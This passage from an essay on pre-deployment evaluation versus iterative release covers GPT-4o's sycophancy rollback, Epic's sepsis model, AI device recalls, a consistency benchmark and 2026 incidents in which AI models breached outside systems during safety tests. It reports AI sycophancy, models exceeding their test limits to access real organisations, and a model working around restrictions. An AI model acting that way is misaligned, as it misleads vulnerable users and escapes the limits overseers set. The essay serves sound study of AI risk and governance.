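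The method also requires past conversations, which a company launching its first chatbot doesn't have, although it could use public ones. When OpenAI's researchers tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts are rough, but an outside auditor could make them too because the data is public.

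A company can use what it learns from the users of each release to test the next one before launch. This may be the best support for iterative deployment.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

A year before it described this method, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

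The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI did assess the new version before launch. The automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company launched on the basis of the good results despite the testers' concerns, and later said this was "the wrong call".

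The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, far less than Tesla's Autopilot recall. OpenAI could act this quickly because it ran the model on its own servers.

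Supporters of iterative deployment can point out that three days of real use exposed what weeks of checks might have missed. But the small trial also involved real use, and its results were misleading because it mainly measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. A larger trial with the same measurements would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

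OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a risk. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as noting that the company's published guidelines for its models already had a section against it. Testing a model against those guidelines is an obvious first step, and OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its process after the withdrawal. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even if the trial data looked good.

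OpenAI learned from its users that they had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, which it could not have learned by testing the model alone. This made flattery more harmful than it would have been in a tool for writing code. But OpenAI could have learned this without releasing the faulty update, because people were already having such conversations with the previous version.

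The quick withdrawal may also give a false impression of how soon companies notice harm. Extreme flattery is easy to see in a single reply. If a slightly more agreeable model made some people lonelier or more dependent over six months, two days of monitoring would not have shown it.

### Medical evidence

Hospitals can measure failures more precisely than chatbot companies, because their records show what later happened to each patient. The best-known example, now several years old, is a model that predicted *sepsis*, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. Epic, an American maker of hospital records software, sold the model, and hundreds of US hospitals were using it before independent researchers published a large study of its accuracy.

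*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked a widely used sepsis prediction model against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight alerts was for a patient who had sepsis. Alerts could have been most useful for sepsis patients whose doctors had not given them antibiotics promptly, but the model identified only 183 of these patients.

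The researchers also calculated how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Random scores would do so half the time. The model did so 63% of the time, while Epic had reported between 76% and 83%.

Wong and colleagues studied a single hospital system, and the model may have worked better elsewhere. But they used past records, so any hospital with enough of them could have checked for the problem in the same way before showing its doctors any alerts. Hospitals needed to test the model locally rather than rely on Epic's own figures, because patients, treatment and record-keeping differ between hospitals. When Epic overhauled the model in 2022, it recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it, the health news site STAT reported.

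Recall records cover many more products in less detail. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It linked 60 of these devices, about 6%, to 182 recalls. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, which tests how a device performs with patients or their data.

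The early recalls could mean that use quickly reveals faults no test could have found, but the link between recalls and missing validation suggests that makers hadn't tested enough. The FDA allows most AI devices onto the American market because they resemble a device already on sale, and it often doesn't require a new trial with patients. The comparison was not an experiment, so neither explanation is certain. Devices with and without validation may differ in other ways, and many of the 950 devices were so new when the researchers counted recalls that any recall had to be an early one.

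### A weakness that repeated testing can find

Some faults that seem to emerge only in live use appear in testing when testers ask the same thing more than once. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and gave them to 18 models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

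The gap between testing and live use matters because people use a product repeatedly. If a model gets each simple step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four steps in a row right only 89% of the time. A company that tests each question once will see the 97% and may not notice how unreliable the model is until customers complain.

Developers can run this exam before launching a model, but earlier launches helped shape it. Work on the exam began with elementary mistakes that people had posted online after those releases. At least one of five models had already got each starting question wrong, so the scores exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Still, the exam shows that developers can find much of this unreliability before launch by repeating their tests. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a group of questions at least once and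 solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, and it was very large for weaker models.

### Harm before release

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, over which California is suing OpenAI, happened during safety testing. OpenAI's models carried it out autonomously, Axios reported. The breach counts against iterative deployment's assumption that a system becomes dangerous mainly when people outside the company start using it.

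AISI discovered a similar incident the same month, in which models had acted against real people outside one of its cybersecurity evaluations. AISI (2026) found that the models had caused no real-world harm but still called the incident serious. Nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

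Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it only after reviewing more records in August, six months after releasing the model. Anthropic could have learned about this behaviour before the launch by reading its test records more thoroughly.

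In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company, unlike toys and cars, for which testing before public release makes sense because the main risk is to the customer. Someone could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue aims of its own during training or internal use. Theft is particularly hard to deal with because a company can end public access to a model but can't retrieve a stolen copy.

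After the Hugging Face breach, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," as Axios reported. The July incidents support his claim for models that can attack computer systems, but it probably goes too far for most AI products. A school's face recognition system can do little harm before pupils use it, and public release still exposes far more people to a chatbot's faults.

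If harm can happen before release, the first assessment should come before wide internal use and, in some cases, before the riskiest tests. METR recommends this, along with better forecasts of a model's capabilities and stronger protection against theft. It still thinks testing before public release will probably be necessary. Testing has its own risks, so companies also need to isolate and monitor the models they test.

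### Which risks a company can learn from

The failures described here differ in how much anyone had to release to find them.

| Failure | How it came to light | Could an earlier check have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Release to all users | Yes, with a specific test or more weight on testers' doubts |
| Epic's missed sepsis cases | A study of hospital records | Yes, by using each hospital's past records |
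| Browser used as a calculator | Use of ChatGPT | Yes, by replaying old conversations |
| Inconsistent answers to easy questions | Users' posts, then repeated tests | Yes, for many of them |
| OpenAI's long-running model working around restrictions | Limited internal use | Perhaps, with much longer tests |
| More people asking ChatGPT for personal advice | Months of public use | Probably not before people started doing it |

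Hindsight makes the third column look too favourable, because the right test is easy to name once the failure is known, and a company can't test for everything that might go wrong. This excuse is weaker for GPT-4o, because OpenAI had already written down that its models should not flatter people, and for the sepsis model, because the missing check concerned the model's main purpose.

Without real use, the hardest failures to find are those that are very rare, develop slowly or depend on people changing their habits. It may take months, for example, to see whether people come to rely too heavily on a chatbot's advice. Determined attackers may also find weaknesses that paid testers missed. A company can reasonably accept some of these risks if each failure does little harm and the company can withdraw the product quickly.

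Learning from use is a bad strategy when the first failure could be catastrophic or permanent. If a model gives someone decisive help in making a biological weapon, the evidence comes only after people have been harmed, and knowing how it happened does little to make up for that.

### Whether the first assessment can wait

A company that relies on learning from release first has to decide that the likely harms are mild, that it will notice them and that it can reverse them. Assessing these risks carefully before launch is already the start of a pre-deployment evaluation. Without that assessment, the company has no good reason to think its product is suitable for this approach.

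The assessment before launch also determines what the company will learn afterwards. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update measured whether users were pleased, so it missed the harm in pleasing them too much. If the company had decided beforehand that sycophancy was a serious risk, it could have tested for sycophancy in the same trial. Predictions made before launch are useful even when wrong, because they show the company where its understanding is poor. OpenAI could measure the errors in its simulations only because it had estimates to compare with the real rates.

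The argument does justify treating the first assessment as provisional. A company should monitor the risks it has identified, start with a limited group where it can, and assess the product again when it has real evidence. It should also repeat the assessment after changes that seem minor. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" after its GPT-4o update, which it had expected to be fairly subtle.

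How thorough the first assessment needs to be depends on the product. A tool that suggests film titles to 100 volunteers may need an hour's thought, while a model that can attack computer networks may need months of testing before its own developers use it widely. A company has a good defence if its early assessment was honest but missed a rare fault, whereas a company that never did one can't credibly claim that it would have found nothing.
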